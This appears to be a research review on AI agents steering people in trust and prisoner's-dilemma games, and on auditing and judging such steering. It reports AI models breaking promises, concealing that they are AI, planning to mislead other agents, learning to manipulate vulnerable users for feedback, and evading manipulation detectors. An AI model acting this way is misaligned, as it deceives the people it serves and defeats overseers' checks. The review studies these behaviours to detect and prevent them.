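*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests which kind of agent people will cooperate with. The "machine penalty" is people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with each other. In the preregistered experiment, 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Mutual cooperation earned each player 70 points and mutual defection 40, while a lone defector got 80 and the partner 10. Before choosing, the two players exchanged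 four short messages.

The partner was either another student or a GPT-4 agent with one of three personas. The selfish persona cared only about its own payoff. The cooperative persona also wanted a high payoff for its partner. The fair persona mainly wanted to maximise its own payoff but also valued fairness and its partner's feelings.

Half of the students knew whether their partners were people or "intelligent machines". Their results were:

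| Partner | Encounters in which both agreed to cooperate | Agreements that people broke | Agreements that the agent broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 75.5% | 45.2% | – |
| Fair agent | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% |
| Cooperative agent | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0% |
| Selfish agent | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% |

People cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other students. The difference of 4 percentage points could be due to chance. Compared with how often they cooperated with other students, they cooperated 17 points less often with cooperative agents and 27 points less often with selfish ones.

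The fair agents matched the human cooperation rate because people reached more agreements with them than with other students, though people also broke those agreements more often. Multiplying the rate of agreement by the rate at which people kept their word shows that people agreed to cooperate and then did so in about 38% of encounters with fair agents, 41% with students and 26% with cooperative agents.

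The evidence that fair agents do better than cooperative ones is weaker than it looks. Among the other half of the students, who knew only that a partner might be a person or a machine, the fair agents' lead shrank to 4 points, which could be chance. In both halves, the students who met fair agents were in a different city from those who met cooperative agents. The comparison between fair agents and people is stronger, because in the second half both groups of students were in Xi'an and their cooperation rates differed by only 2 points.

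### Whether the broken promises helped

The model received a persona but no training or reward during the experiment, so no score rose when a promise worked or when breaking one helped the agent. The results therefore do not show that fairness taught the agents a useful kind of deceit.

The agents steered people because they were instructed to. Whatever its persona, each agent had to choose an ideal pair of moves for the round and write a message to convince its partner to go along. The agents were also instructed not to reveal that they were AI assistants. The prompt contained no instruction to make, keep or break promises.

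Wang and colleagues report that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises. On their fitted curve, human cooperation is about 32% with an agent that never breaks a promise, 37% or 38% with one that breaks about 18% of them, and 19% with one that breaks 72%, as the selfish agents did. This is a correlation across all three kinds of agent. The cooperative agents never broke a promise, so the rise at the start of the curve depends heavily on comparing them with the fair agents, which also wrote different messages and met students in a different city. To find out whether broken promises increase cooperation, researchers would have to vary how often an agent breaks them while keeping its persona the same.

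There is also no obvious way the broken promises could have helped. People never met the same partner twice, so they had no reason to fear that an agent would punish them later. The broken promises also gave someone who cared only about money slightly more reason to betray the fair agent than the kind one. A person who defects gains 10 points if the agent cooperates and 30 if it defects, so defecting gains 10 points against an agent that always keeps its word and an average of about 12 against one that breaks 9.6% of its promises.

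Annotators with research experience in game theory read the agents' written reasoning and attributed the fair agents' breaches mainly to caution or a dislike of unequal results. They saw no intention to exploit. Caution would have been sensible, since the person defected while the agent kept its word in at least 47% of agreements with a fair agent. The agent defected while the person kept their word in at most 9.6%.

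An agent that cared only about equality would have had reason to break far more promises. If it keeps its word, the gap between the players is 0 points when the person cooperates and 70 when the person defects. If it breaks its word, these gaps are reversed. It minimises the expected gap by defecting whenever it thinks the person is more likely than not to defect. Of the people who had agreed to cooperate with a fair agent, 57% did defect. Such an agent would betray everyone it could not tell apart from that majority, including people who kept their promises and would get 10 points instead of 70 as a result. Giving some weight to the partner's payoff, or to honesty, would change the calculation.

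People's expectations of one another explain more than the broken promises do. The students earned a bonus for correctly guessing how often others in their group had cooperated. On average they guessed 54% with fair agents, 39% with cooperative agents and 37% with people, and these guesses were the strongest predictor of whether a student cooperated. But the students guessed after the game, so those who had cooperated may have assumed that others did the same.

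People rated the kind agents as more trustworthy but less intelligent than the fair agents. Among people playing with agents, perceived intelligence predicted cooperation, but perceived trustworthiness did not.

### Why people take advantage of kind machines

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, tested two explanations for the machine penalty: people may expect machines to be selfish, or they may expect machines to cooperate, and feel free to take advantage of them. Participants played each game once, with either a person or an AI agent that imitated human choices.

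In one version of the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points for each side or let the second player choose between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first gets nothing. Among second players, 75% chose 70 points each when the first player was a person, and 34% did when it was an AI agent.

Mistrust can't explain this, because the second players already knew that the first player had trusted them. They had also expected trust from the AI agent (83%) about as often as from a person (79%). As first players, people trusted an AI agent with the decision 78% of the time and a person 74% of the time.

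People seem to have exploited AI agents for the money rather than to beat them. The stag hunt separates these motives, because a player who defects against a cooperative partner scores more than the partner but earns 50 points instead of 100. In that game, people cooperated at similar rates with AI agents (80%) and with other people (86%). In the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always pays more, they cooperated 36% of the time with AI agents and 49% with people. They reported guilt about exploiting a person but not about exploiting an AI agent.

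These results help explain why an agent that always cooperates gets less cooperation than a person would. But a fair agent is also a machine, so they don't explain why it might do better. Perhaps people take a partner more seriously if it sometimes refuses to be exploited. That would fit the intelligence ratings in the GPT-4 experiment, but neither study tested it directly.

Results from later experiments differ on when the penalty appears. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) found no difference between artificial and human partners in one-shot games. In games with a fixed number of rounds, people cooperated less with the artificial agent, and more often defected while expecting it to cooperate, even though the agent was playing for a real person who bore the loss.

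However, keeping promises doesn't always leave a machine worse off. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60% to 80% of people proposed cooperation, committed to it and followed through when their partner did the same across trials. It made no difference whether that partner was a person or an AI.

### When the same partner returns

An agent that meets a person repeatedly can respond to being exploited, so it isn't limited to constant kindness or broken promises. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. They told participants when their partner was an AI. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so it lasted five rounds on average and nobody knew which round would be the last. Each person played seven games, and the model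 started each one with no memory of earlier games.

Without chat, people cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds. One conversation before the first round raised this to 84%, and talking before every round raised it to 85%. People who talked with another person before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who talked with the model, though this gap was no longer statistically clear in the last three games.

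The groups differed in other ways too. The people who chatted with the model were in Lancaster, while those who played it without chat and those who played another person were in Birmingham. People also had 120 seconds per round to talk to the model but 40 to talk to each other. These differences probably don't explain the 35-point effect of chat, but they could explain the smaller gap between the model and human partners.

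The model usually behaved like tit-for-tat. It opened with cooperation in at least about nine in ten games, and when cooperation broke down, the person had nearly always defected first. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 points a round and mutual defection 17, while a lone defector got 37 and the partner nothing. Over an average game of five rounds, someone who always cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner earns 150 points. Someone who always defects earns 37 in the first round and 17 in each of the other four, or 105 in total. If the partner always cooperated, the defector would earn 185. An agent that defects in response to defection therefore makes cooperation the more profitable choice, without having to mislead anyone.

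It also helps if people know the rule. When the model stated a rule in the chat, it was almost always a reciprocal one or a threat to stop cooperating after a defection. Counting people and the model together, players who promised to cooperate as long as the other did kept their word at least 94% of the time. The GPT-4 experiment gave people no such incentive to cooperate, because they had a new partner every round and defecting always gave them a higher payoff.

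This steers people through an open offer, like the trustee's announcement that it will return half of every investment. People have little to complain about if the agent follows its rule to the end, but some may stop checking whether it does. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that with chat before every round, 40% of people cooperated unconditionally with the model, compared with 15% with a human partner, and that none played tit-for-tat with the model, compared with 40% with a person. A partner like MAX, which built up trust before cutting its repayments, would do well against unconditional cooperators.

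The estimates are uncertain because someone who always cooperates and someone who plays tit-for-tat make the same choices until a player defects. When people could talk to the model before each choice, only 16% of rounds came after a defection.

Anwar and Georgalos varied the communication and the partner's identity. Their results show that a language model can sustain cooperation with people by responding predictably to defection. Because they did not vary the model's aims, the results do not show whether a fair objective contributed to that cooperation.

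### From prompts to training

A persona lasts only as long as the instructions that describe it, but training changes the model itself. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) used training to change a model's assumptions about people instead of rewarding it for treating them well. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on more than 12,000 invented documents each, including news articles, research papers and forum threads. The two sets of documents had the same tasks and settings, but one described people who use AI assistants as mostly trying to help others (the prosocial version) and the other described them as mostly trying to exploit others (the antisocial version).

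The trained models then played the investor in a one-round trust game, with $10 to send and the amount tripled. The researchers showed them a record of the other player's ten previous exchanges, in which that player had either repaid well or kept nearly everything. Sometimes a random device, not the player, decided the repayments. On average, the models sent:

| Record and who decides the repayment | Prosocial version | Antisocial version |
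|---|---|---|
| Good record, a person | about $8.60 | $7.30 |
| Good record, a user of an AI assistant | about $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Good record, a random device | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Bad record, a person | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Bad record, a random device | $5.40 | $7.20 |

The antisocial version distrusted people in particular, since it sent $7.20 when a device with the same bad record decided the repayment. The prosocial version sent $4.30 even to someone who had kept nearly everything ten times in a row, so a partner could exploit its trust much as people exploited the cooperative GPT-4 agents. Oddly, it sent nothing when the person had done so only three times.

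Distrust also led to deception. In a simulation, five agents shared a resource. One was an antisocial model, and the other four could sustain the resource without it. In all 15 runs the group used up the resource within a year, and each time the antisocial model had privately planned in the first month to mislead the others. With one prosocial model instead, 14 of the 15 groups lasted the full year. The documents had described how people behave and did not instruct the model to deceive anyone. A model told or rewarded to be fair could therefore treat people quite differently depending on what it has learned to expect from them.

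Kumar and colleagues don't show what a reward for fairness would do to people, because their prosocial version was not trained to act prosocially and its partners were simulated. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports using reinforcement learning to train a small language model, with some agents given a related reward, the sum of both players' earnings. Those agents cooperated. Others, trained with a form of opponent shaping called Advantage Alignment, cooperated more selectively. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with one another and with a partner that always cooperated, but defected against one that always defected. In a second game, they cooperated with the agents trained on summed earnings and avoided exploitation by selfishly trained ones.

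Unlike many people in the Karpus experiments, these selective agents did not exploit a partner that always cooperated. When ShapeLLM was rewarded for its own payoff, it used similar influence to exploit its partner. But the selective agents and ShapeLLM were only paired with other programs. A method that is safe for a program that always cooperates may not be safe for a person, who can misread a message or trust a partner for bad reasons.

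Training on people's reactions brings a different risk, which is that models can learn to manipulate people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) rewarded language models for positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this got them better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else normally. Safety training and filtering out bad answers with another model helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes making the manipulation subtler.

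A fairness reward could have the same flaw if it depended on what people report. An agent rewarded whenever a user says a deal was fair can improve either the deal or the user's opinion of it, and with some users, changing the opinion will be easier. Measuring fairness from earnings, as FAIR's reward did, removes the benefit of just convincing people that a deal was fair. The agent would still have a reason to treat each person according to how they respond, so two people with the same claim to fair treatment could face very different tactics.

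## How steering by a fair agent could be detected

A fair final result doesn't show how the agent produced it. Suppose two people each play ten rounds, and each ends with 220 units, the same as the trustee. The first person sends 12 units every round and gets 14 back, which splits every round evenly. The second person starts by sending 4 units, and the trustee returns three quarters of the tripled amount in the first two rounds. The person gradually raises the investment to 20 units, while the trustee lowers its repayments to about a third of the tripled amount. Both people send 120 units in total and get 140 back. Someone who saw only the totals would not know that the second trustee had overpaid at first, perhaps to attract larger investments.

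FAIR's training score depends on the same totals, so it can't distinguish the two games either. Researchers would need to find out whether the agent chose its repayments for their effect on later investments. They could look for evidence in the agent's play, its training, simulations, behaviour logs and the experiences of the people who played.

### Comparing answers to the same investment

The easiest check needs only a record of each round's investment and repayment. An agent that balances each round separately should respond to a given investment the same way in every round. Dezfouli and colleagues found that FAIR instead repaid small investments more generously early in the game than later.

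Suppose one person sends 4 units in round two, and the agent returns 9 of the 12 it receives. Another person sends 4 units in round nine, and the agent returns 3. An agent that balanced each round separately would return nothing both times, because that leaves the smallest possible gap between the person and the agent, 4 units. Returning 9 puts the person 22 units ahead for the round. The agent accepts a larger gap in round two than in round nine, when the person has less time left to invest more.

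Ordinary reciprocity can produce the same pattern. Suppose a trustee returns half of the tripled amount if the investment has risen or stayed the same since the last round, and a quarter if it has fallen. This rule doesn't depend on the round number or on what might happen in later rounds. But small investments early in a game come mostly from people who are starting cautiously, while small investments late in the game come mostly from people who have lost trust. If 80% of the small early investments and 20% of the small late ones are at least as large as the previous round's investment, the trustee returns an average of 45% of the tripled amount early and 30% late.

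Researchers who compared only rounds with similar histories would soon run out of data. The 155 people who played FAIR provide 1,395 rounds that have a previous round. Sorting these by round number and by the five ranges of current and previous investment gives 225 combinations, with an average of about six rounds in each. Sorting them by the last repayment or the current earnings gap as well would leave even fewer.

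A researcher can test the trained FAIR network directly by giving it the same history and investment and changing only the round number, which is one of its inputs. If the repayment changes, a different history can't be the cause, though the change could still mean only that the agent will correct a gap later. Some combinations, such as round two with the memory of a long game, would never occur in a real game, so the network's response to them would mean little.

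Economists face the same problem with people. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, point out that choices in a repeated game don't show whether someone cooperates only because the game will continue. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, the second mover stated in advance how they would answer each possible move, both if the game was about to end and if it was going to continue. A player who answers cooperation with cooperation only when the game continues is building a reputation. Most of the cooperation was strategic in this way.

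Johnsen and Kvaløy (2014), in *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?*, instead made the second meeting a surprise for about half of their 196 participants, who all played the trust game twice with the same partner. Trustees who knew about the second meeting beforehand were more trustworthy at the first. At the second, participants who had known about it lost an average of 22% of what they sent, while those who were surprised gained 28%. Some of the early trustworthiness therefore seems to have been a way to attract later trust. Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014), in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, reached a similar conclusion about sacrifices in another repeated game, though past kindness also had a subtler effect.

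According to *A Model of Trust Processes in Borderline Personality Disorder*, a review of the clinical research, people with the disorder were less likely than the comparison group to coax a partner back after cooperation broke down. People therefore steer each other in ordinary play, and an agent that resembles a human trustee may still be steering.

Comparing an agent's behavior across rounds can also miss steering. An agent that always returns half of the investment would pass this test, even if training had selected that rule because it brings in large investments.

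### Retraining the agent against people who do not react

A more direct check is to remove the agent's influence and see whether its policy changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The weights of a finished FAIR network no longer change, so researchers would have to repeat the training with the influence removed.

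A comparison agent would keep FAIR's reward, network and repayment options, but would train on investments recorded in earlier games instead of a simulated investor. This would produce a fair agent that does not steer, which the 2020 study lacked.

If FAIR opened generously and the new agent did not, FAIR probably learned to open that way because doing so raised investments. But the difference could also be due to chance, since two training runs with the same reward can end in different policies.

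The new agent might start out generous for no reason. If someone sends 10 units every round, returning 15 and then 5 gives the same totals as returning 10 twice, so the reward doesn't favour either. Researchers should therefore train perhaps twenty agents of each kind and look for a consistent difference between the two groups.

The choice of recorded games also matters, as it does for any non-steering baseline. Repeating training with records from several kinds of trustee would show whether the conclusion depends on this choice.

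*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* provides a precedent in its small tests of whether a learner exploits its influence over later data. In one test, the learner predicts a series of targets and fails to the extent that its first prediction is above 0.5, which is a sign that it is acting to make its later task easier. However, a remedy that stopped this behaviour in the small tests did not work well in a simulation of content recommendation. An agent that passes in a ten-round trust game might likewise steer people in a richer setting.

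Retraining also requires the training code and the human data, so an outside auditor who has only the finished agent can't do it without the developer's help.

### Simulating what the person would have done

Retraining can show that an agent learned to use its influence, but researchers also need to know how much that influence changes people's choices and earnings. They can estimate this by having the finished agent and several other trustees play against the same learner model. This requires the agent and enough human data to fit the model, but not the original training code.

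Suppose the simulations gave these average results:

| Trustee | Total invested | Person's earnings | Trustee's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair agent | 120 | 220 | 220 |
| Fair agent trained without influence | 70 | 170 | 170 |
| Random repayments | 100 | 250 | 150 |

The fair agent raises investments in both comparisons. With it, the person earns 50 units more than with the agent trained without influence, 30 less than with the random trustee, and 20 more than if they never invested. A researcher who reported only the change in investments would show that the agent influences people, but not whether it leaves them worse off.

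Researchers can also change one repayment at a time. They could stop a simulated game after the person has sent 4 units, then continue it once with a repayment of 25% and once with 75%. The average difference in later investments over many simulations is the predicted effect of repaying 75% instead of 25%. If the agent regularly makes repayments that widen the immediate gap but have a large predicted effect on later investments, it is probably steering.

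All these figures depend on the learner model, which may be inaccurate for games unlike those it was fitted to. If the random trustee chose equally often among the five repayment levels, a game with three repayments of at least 75% followed by seven of at most 25% would occur about once in 9,500 games. The 232 games used to fit the 2020 model would almost certainly not include one, so the model's predictions of how people respond in such a game would be extrapolations.

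Training makes this problem worse because the agent searches for whatever scores best against the model of people, and so tends to find places where the model is easier to steer than real people are. An auditor who uses the same model will overestimate the agent's influence. In the bandit task, for example, the trained agent steered simulated players more strongly than real people, though differences between the groups of participants may explain part of this. Auditing with a second model, fitted to different people, would be safer.

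Recommender systems have a similar problem. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a network that estimates how users' preferences would have developed under a different recommendation policy. The researchers tested it on simulated users, whose true responses they could look up. They attribute its errors partly to having to predict the effects of a policy unlike the one in its training data.

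A model that predicts people's individual choices well may still be poor at simulating a whole game, because each simulated choice becomes part of the history for the next one. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human data from 160 experiments, and concluded that it is a significant step towards predicting behaviour but not yet a reliable simulator of participants. Smaller networks can do better in familiar tasks. In *mini-psych-agent* (2026), recurrent networks fitted to human choices played on their own and reproduced the behaviour of new participants on all 14 features the researchers could compare.

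Better data would make the simulations more trustworthy. *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem* (2026) compares a network trained on human choices in deliberately selected environments with one trained on choices in random environments. The first network matched people's choices more closely on two unfamiliar sequences, with 33% less training data. For the trust game, this suggests collecting human games with long runs of generous or poor repayments instead of random ones.

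Some of that data already exists in the 155 games with FAIR and the 209 with MAX, which contain the kinds of runs that random play rarely produces. Researchers could first check how well the old learner model predicts people's investments in these games, especially in later rounds, and then refit it. Dezfouli and colleagues proposed repeating such a cycle until people respond as intended, and conjectured that it would often succeed. An auditor could use the same cycle to improve estimates of an agent's influence.

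### Auditing behaviour logs

An auditor without access to the agent may still have records of what people did. *Attractor Inversion*, a paper by George, Iyer and colleagues from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes a way to find signs of steering in such records. The method fits small recurrent networks, each with a memory of only four numbers, to people's choices. This memory size worked best in all 25 cross-validation tests, which check a model on data left out of the fitting.

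A network this small is easy to analyse. One can feed it the same event repeatedly, such as choosing an option and getting no reward, and see where its prediction settles. This value is called a fixed point. For example, if a preference score changes after each such event to 0.8 times its old value plus 0.1, it will settle at 0.5, because 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5.

In the bandit task, the fixed point for an unrewarded choice moved from −0.24 in ordinary play to +1.11 when a trained adversary controlled the rewards. If these scores are the log odds of choosing the same option again, people who kept getting nothing from an option would choose it again 44% of the time in ordinary play and 75% of the time under the adversary. In the go/no-go task, the fixed point for the rare symbol moved from −2.81 to +1.32, and the one for the common symbol split into several unstable points.

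George and colleagues also report that a person's fixed point in ordinary play predicts how susceptible they will be (a correlation of −0.60). The 36% of people who resisted the adversary were almost indifferent between the options beforehand. But if susceptibility means the change from a person's own starting point, part of this correlation is automatic. If everyone ends up in roughly the same place, those who started furthest away must move the most, and each extra unit at the start would reduce the change by one unit. George and colleagues found a reduction of 0.86.

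The proposed alarm would fit one of these networks to each user's records and flag anyone whose fixed point moved outside the normal range. Such an alarm could be inaccurate for individuals even if the difference between groups is clear. Suppose 1% of 10,000 users are being steered, and the alarm catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. It would flag 90 steered users and 495 others, so only about 15% of its warnings would be correct.

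An unusual fixed point can also arise without steering. If an option tends to give rewards again after a few failures, it makes sense to stay with it, whether or not anyone designed the rewards to influence people. The method therefore detects an unusual response to rewards, and the auditor still has to find out why the rewards followed that pattern.

George and colleagues studied adversarial agents in the bandit and go/no-go tasks, so nobody knows yet whether their method would work on a fair agent. In the trust game, the fixed point could be the investment a person settles on if the trustee keeps returning the same share. The 2020 learner model for this game has a memory of three numbers, which would be small enough to analyse. Dezfouli and colleagues' supplement lists larger memories for the other tasks: ten numbers for the human bandit data and eight for go/no-go.

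Each person makes only ten choices in the trust game, too few to fit a separate network. A researcher would have to fit one network to the whole group and use it to track individuals, which would make alarms about any one person less reliable.

The normal range would also be hard to define. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, a meta-analysis, found that changes in people's investments depend mainly on how much their partner returns. People should therefore settle on higher investments with any generous trustee than with a stingy one. To attribute a shift to steering, the auditor would need a comparison group that received similar repayments from a trustee who was not steering.

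With language-model agents, the logs also contain conversations. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) tested how well Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o could detect manipulation in conversations between simulated users and AI assistants. When asked for a yes-or-no answer, the detectors almost never flagged a benign assistant, but they missed 73% of the malicious ones. Asking for a score from 0 to 10 and flagging even low scores reduced the misses to 20%. Assistants that planned their strategy beforehand scored lower for manipulation, yet the simulated users complied with them more often.

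These models are old, and newer ones may be better detectors. But the assistants in this experiment had instructions to lead users towards bad decisions. A fair agent that promises a good repayment and delivers it for several rounds would write far less that looks suspicious. The auditor would have to compare its promises with what it later did.

### Studying the people who dealt with the agent

Akbulut and colleagues measured separately how often a model tries to manipulate people (its propensity) and how much it changes their beliefs and behaviour (its efficacy). Participants discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro. The model had instructions to use manipulative tactics with one group, while with another it had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive anyone. A third group read information cards that favoured one side.

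In the public-policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one manipulative tactic when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it only had a hidden goal. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did on several measures, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief, while disparaging other people was associated with larger ones.

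The relationship varied by topic. In the investment task, instructions to manipulate made the model better at strengthening people's existing views, but not significantly better at reversing them or getting people to commit money. In the supplement task, the model with only a hidden goal strengthened people's views less than the cards did.

Separating propensity from efficacy would also be useful in the trust game. An agent's propensity could be how often it makes a repayment that an agent trained without influence would not make in the same situation. Its efficacy could be how much people's investments and earnings differ from those of people who play the agent trained without influence. FAIR, for instance, could not get GPT-4 to invest much, but this doesn't rule out a propensity to steer.

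The people tested should resemble those who will deal with the agent. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded significantly differently from those in the UK or the US. Simulated people are a poor substitute for real participants, since the model used manipulative tactics more often in artificial conversations than in real ones.

Another approach is to find out whether people noticed the influence. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss hypothetical financial or emotional decisions with one of three AI agents. One tried to help, one had a hidden harmful aim, and one also had a list of psychological tactics. Afterwards, some participants mentioned signs that the agent had an ulterior motive:

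| Decision and agent | Decisions that shifted to a harmful option | People who mentioned signs of influence | People who found the agent helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, helpful agent | 28.3% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Financial, hidden aim | 61.4% | 13.2% | 86.8% |
| Financial, hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 28.9% | 78.9% |
| Emotional, helpful agent | 12.8% | 2.5% | 87.1% |
| Emotional, hidden aim | 42.3% | 8.1% | 86.4% |
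| Emotional, hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 9.7% | 75.6% |

The abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 35.8% for the helpful agent and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden aim. Either way, most people who dealt with a manipulative agent did not mention any influence and found the agent helpful. Low complaint rates and good reviews are therefore weak evidence that an agent isn't steering people.

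The researchers didn't ask directly about ulterior motives, so more people may have noticed than said so. People may also have only a vague sense of being steered. A participant in the pilot interviews for Smith and colleagues' labelling experiment described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how." In the main experiment, people who saw the labels rated the advice as more biased and the agent as less well-intentioned.

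For a fair agent, asking people what they expect before they see each repayment would be more useful. If someone sends 16 units in round eight and expects half of the tripled amount, or 24 units, but gets 14, their trust was misplaced by 10 units. If most people predict the falling repayments correctly and keep investing anyway, misplaced trust is a poor explanation for their choices. A small bonus for accurate predictions would encourage honest answers. But being asked might make people more suspicious, so researchers should leave the question out for some participants and check whether those participants invest differently.

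### A study that combines the tests

Researchers could do much of the work before recruiting new participants. They would refit the learner model to the existing human games and train about twenty agents against it with FAIR's reward. They would train another twenty with the same reward on recorded investments, which don't react to what the agent does. Both groups of agents should receive the running totals so that neither has to guess the current earnings gap. The researchers would then compare how the agents respond to the same situations in different rounds, and simulate games with a learner model fitted to other people.

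If the two kinds of agent differed, the next step would be to assign people at random to four groups:

| Group | Trustee | What comparing it with the first group would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fair agent | An agent trained on simulated people who react | – |
| No steering | An agent with the same reward, trained on recorded investments | The effect of steering on investments and earnings |
| Replay | The same repayment percentages as in another person's game with the fair agent | The effect of adapting to the individual |
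| Informed | The fair agent, with its usual repayment pattern explained beforehand | The effect of not knowing the pattern |

Every participant should know whether the partner is a program, because knowing this can change how people respond to fairness. The researchers should record both players' totals, how many people finish below 200 units, what people expected, and whether they noticed any attempt to influence them.

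If the fair agent opened more generously than the agent without steering but people invested equally with both, its steering would have had little effect. If people invested more with the fair agent, and informed people did the same and earned as much, its influence would not depend on keeping the pattern secret. If informed people held back in later rounds and earned more, uninformed people would have lost money through misplaced trust. If people invested just as much in the replay group, the general pattern of repayments would explain most of the effect, and the agent would not need to adapt to each person.

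The agent without steering could return nothing on small investments, so cautious people would lose what they sent. The researchers could protect them by topping up any participant's total below 200 units after the game.

The study need not be large. If the standard deviation of people's total investments is 50 units, about 100 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 units. At the 2020 payment rates, 400 participants would cost roughly $1,000. Detecting a difference of 10 units would require about 400 people per group.

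An auditor with only the finished agent could still run the fair-agent, replay and informed groups. These groups would show how the agent affects people and whether the effect depends on people not knowing the agent's pattern. But without the retrained agent, the auditor could not tell whether the generous opening was there to win trust or would have appeared anyway.

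## Whether a fair outcome justifies steering

Suppose such a study found that a fair agent does open generously in order to attract larger investments. Its designer could still defend it with four claims:

1. Any repayment affects what the investor does next, so the agent can't avoid influencing people.
2. The outcome is fair.
3. The person is no worse off.
4. The person would agree to the steering if someone asked.

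The defence needs all four. For example, an influence that nobody can avoid may still do harm, and people may refuse an arrangement that is both fair and harmless.

### Unavoidable influence

The first claim is familiar from the debate about nudges. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the term for subtle, non-coercive influences deliberately built into a choice to help people choose better. Some defenders of nudges point out that a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, so it may as well be the healthy food. A trustee likewise has to repay some amount, even if it is zero.

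The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation gives the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. That doesn't excuse him when he deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes.

The designer could reply that Jones did wrong because he made his rival late, and that a deliberate but harmless bump would hardly matter. That seems right. The example shows that an influence can be wrong even if some influence was unavoidable, but it does not show that every deliberate influence is wrong.

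An agent that ignores its influence on people isn't necessarily blameless either. A fair trustee that doesn't steer may cost cautious people the money they sent, and a designer who could foresee this is responsible for that loss too.

The comparison with nudges also helps the designer less than it seems to. A nudge is meant to benefit the person who chooses. Critics still object that this is paternalistic, or that many nudges work through biases outside people's awareness, and philosophers have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. FAIR's reward counted only the gap between the two totals. Any benefit to the person was a by-product, so its designers can't claim that the reward made it steer people for their own good.

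### Who decides what is fair

Dezfouli and colleagues chose equal totals as FAIR's objective, but other standards of fairness divide the same money differently. If a person sends 120 units over ten rounds, the two players end up with 440 units between them, which is 220 each under an equal split.

If shares should follow contribution, the investor has a claim to more, having supplied all the money that the experimenter tripled. Returning the stake and splitting the gain would leave the investor with 320 units and the trustee with 120. If shares should follow need, the investor should get all 440, because the investor is a person and the trustee is a program, which needs nothing unless it is playing on behalf of somebody who does. If shares should follow desert, they depend on what the players have done. The investor may deserve something for taking a risk, and the trustee may deserve something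 for repaying honestly, but this principle doesn't determine how much either should get.

The designer can reply that equality is a sensible default between strangers when nobody has a special claim, and this is reasonable for a short laboratory game. But when people in the public goods experiment voted, about two thirds chose a rule based largely on relative contribution over an even split.

Steering also makes the standard harder to dispute. If a trustee openly proposes equal totals, the investor can argue for a larger share or refuse to play. An investor who doesn't know the trustee's aim can't object to it in either way.

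### No worse off than what?

The third claim is false for some people, since with equal totals, anyone who invests less than half of their money ends up with less than the 200 units they could have kept. A designer could fix this with a guaranteed minimum. Without one, an average gain isn't enough to justify the steering to the people who lose. For example, if 90 people gain 30 units each and 10 people lose 40 each, the average gain is still 23 units.

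The designer might say that those ten took a good gamble and were unlucky. People do accept such gambles, and someone who knew the odds would have little to complain about. But this defence works only if the ten knew what they were betting on, so it depends on the fourth claim.

### Agreement that nobody asked for

If you take your neighbour's ladder without asking while she is at home, she can complain even if she would gladly have lent it. What someone would have agreed to matters more when you can't ask them, as when a doctor treats an unconscious patient. An investor is present in every round and could say whether they agree to being steered.

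Whether people would agree may also depend on how much they are told. Many would probably agree to play with a partner that aims for equal earnings, but fewer might agree if they knew that it overpays them at first so that they will send more, and then repays less. An investor who knew this could take the early overpayments and stop investing before the repayments fell.

The agent loses nothing by informing people if they would still invest just as much. If they would invest less, they may not accept the steering.

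The investor's decision to keep investing doesn't show that the steering is justified. People can't refuse a method of influence they don't know about, even though the investor can always stop sending money. Medical ethicists also widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If manipulative steering produced the decision to keep investing, that decision can't count as consent to the steering.

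People can, however, agree to some secrecy in advance. Patients in a drug trial agree that they may receive a placebo without knowing it. Investors could agree to play with an agent that may vary its repayments to encourage investment, without learning when it will do so. This is actual consent, which requires the designer to explain the general policy first.

### What would make the steering wrong

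The trustee in the earlier example overpays in the first two rounds and later repays less, so that both players finish with 220 units. Whether the trustee does anything wrong depends partly on what makes manipulation wrong.

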